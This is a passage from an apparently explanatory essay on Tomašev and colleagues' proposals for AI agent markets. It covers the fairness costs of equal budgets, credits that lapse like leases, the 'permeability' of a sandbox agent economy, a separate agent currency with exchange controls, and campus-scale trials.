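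Fairness can also reduce output. If equal budgets send a processor to someone who makes 60 with it instead of someone who would have made 100, the loss is 40. And the auction covers only what is in the pool, so an equal chance at ten processor hours makes little difference if a rich user can buy a thousand elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest issuing new credits at intervals so that the allocation can follow changing needs. If each purchase lapsed before the next round, the effect would be similar to a lease, although they don't propose leases as such. An agent that won early could not keep its advantage forever, but it would have little reason to improve a resource it was about to lose.

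### Keeping agent markets partly separate

Tomašev and colleagues use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of markets where agents trade with one another. Its *permeability* is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a huge and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes.

Regulators could make the agent economy less permeable by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. The main aim is to contain crises like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden market collapse. Exchange controls might also limit the losses people suffer when no one's rights are violated. For instance, if agents' currency couldn't buy farmland, agents couldn't use it to outbid people. But landowners who would have sold at the higher price would lose money, and a completely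 sealed agent economy would be no use to anyone.

Permeability is also hard to control because it depends on everyone's choices. A company that connects its agents to ordinary markets may win customers from competitors that don't. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials first, for example on a university campus's energy grid. Such a trial could reveal technical faults, but it would be a weak test of whether the controls hold, because evading them would earn much less on a campus than in a whole economy.
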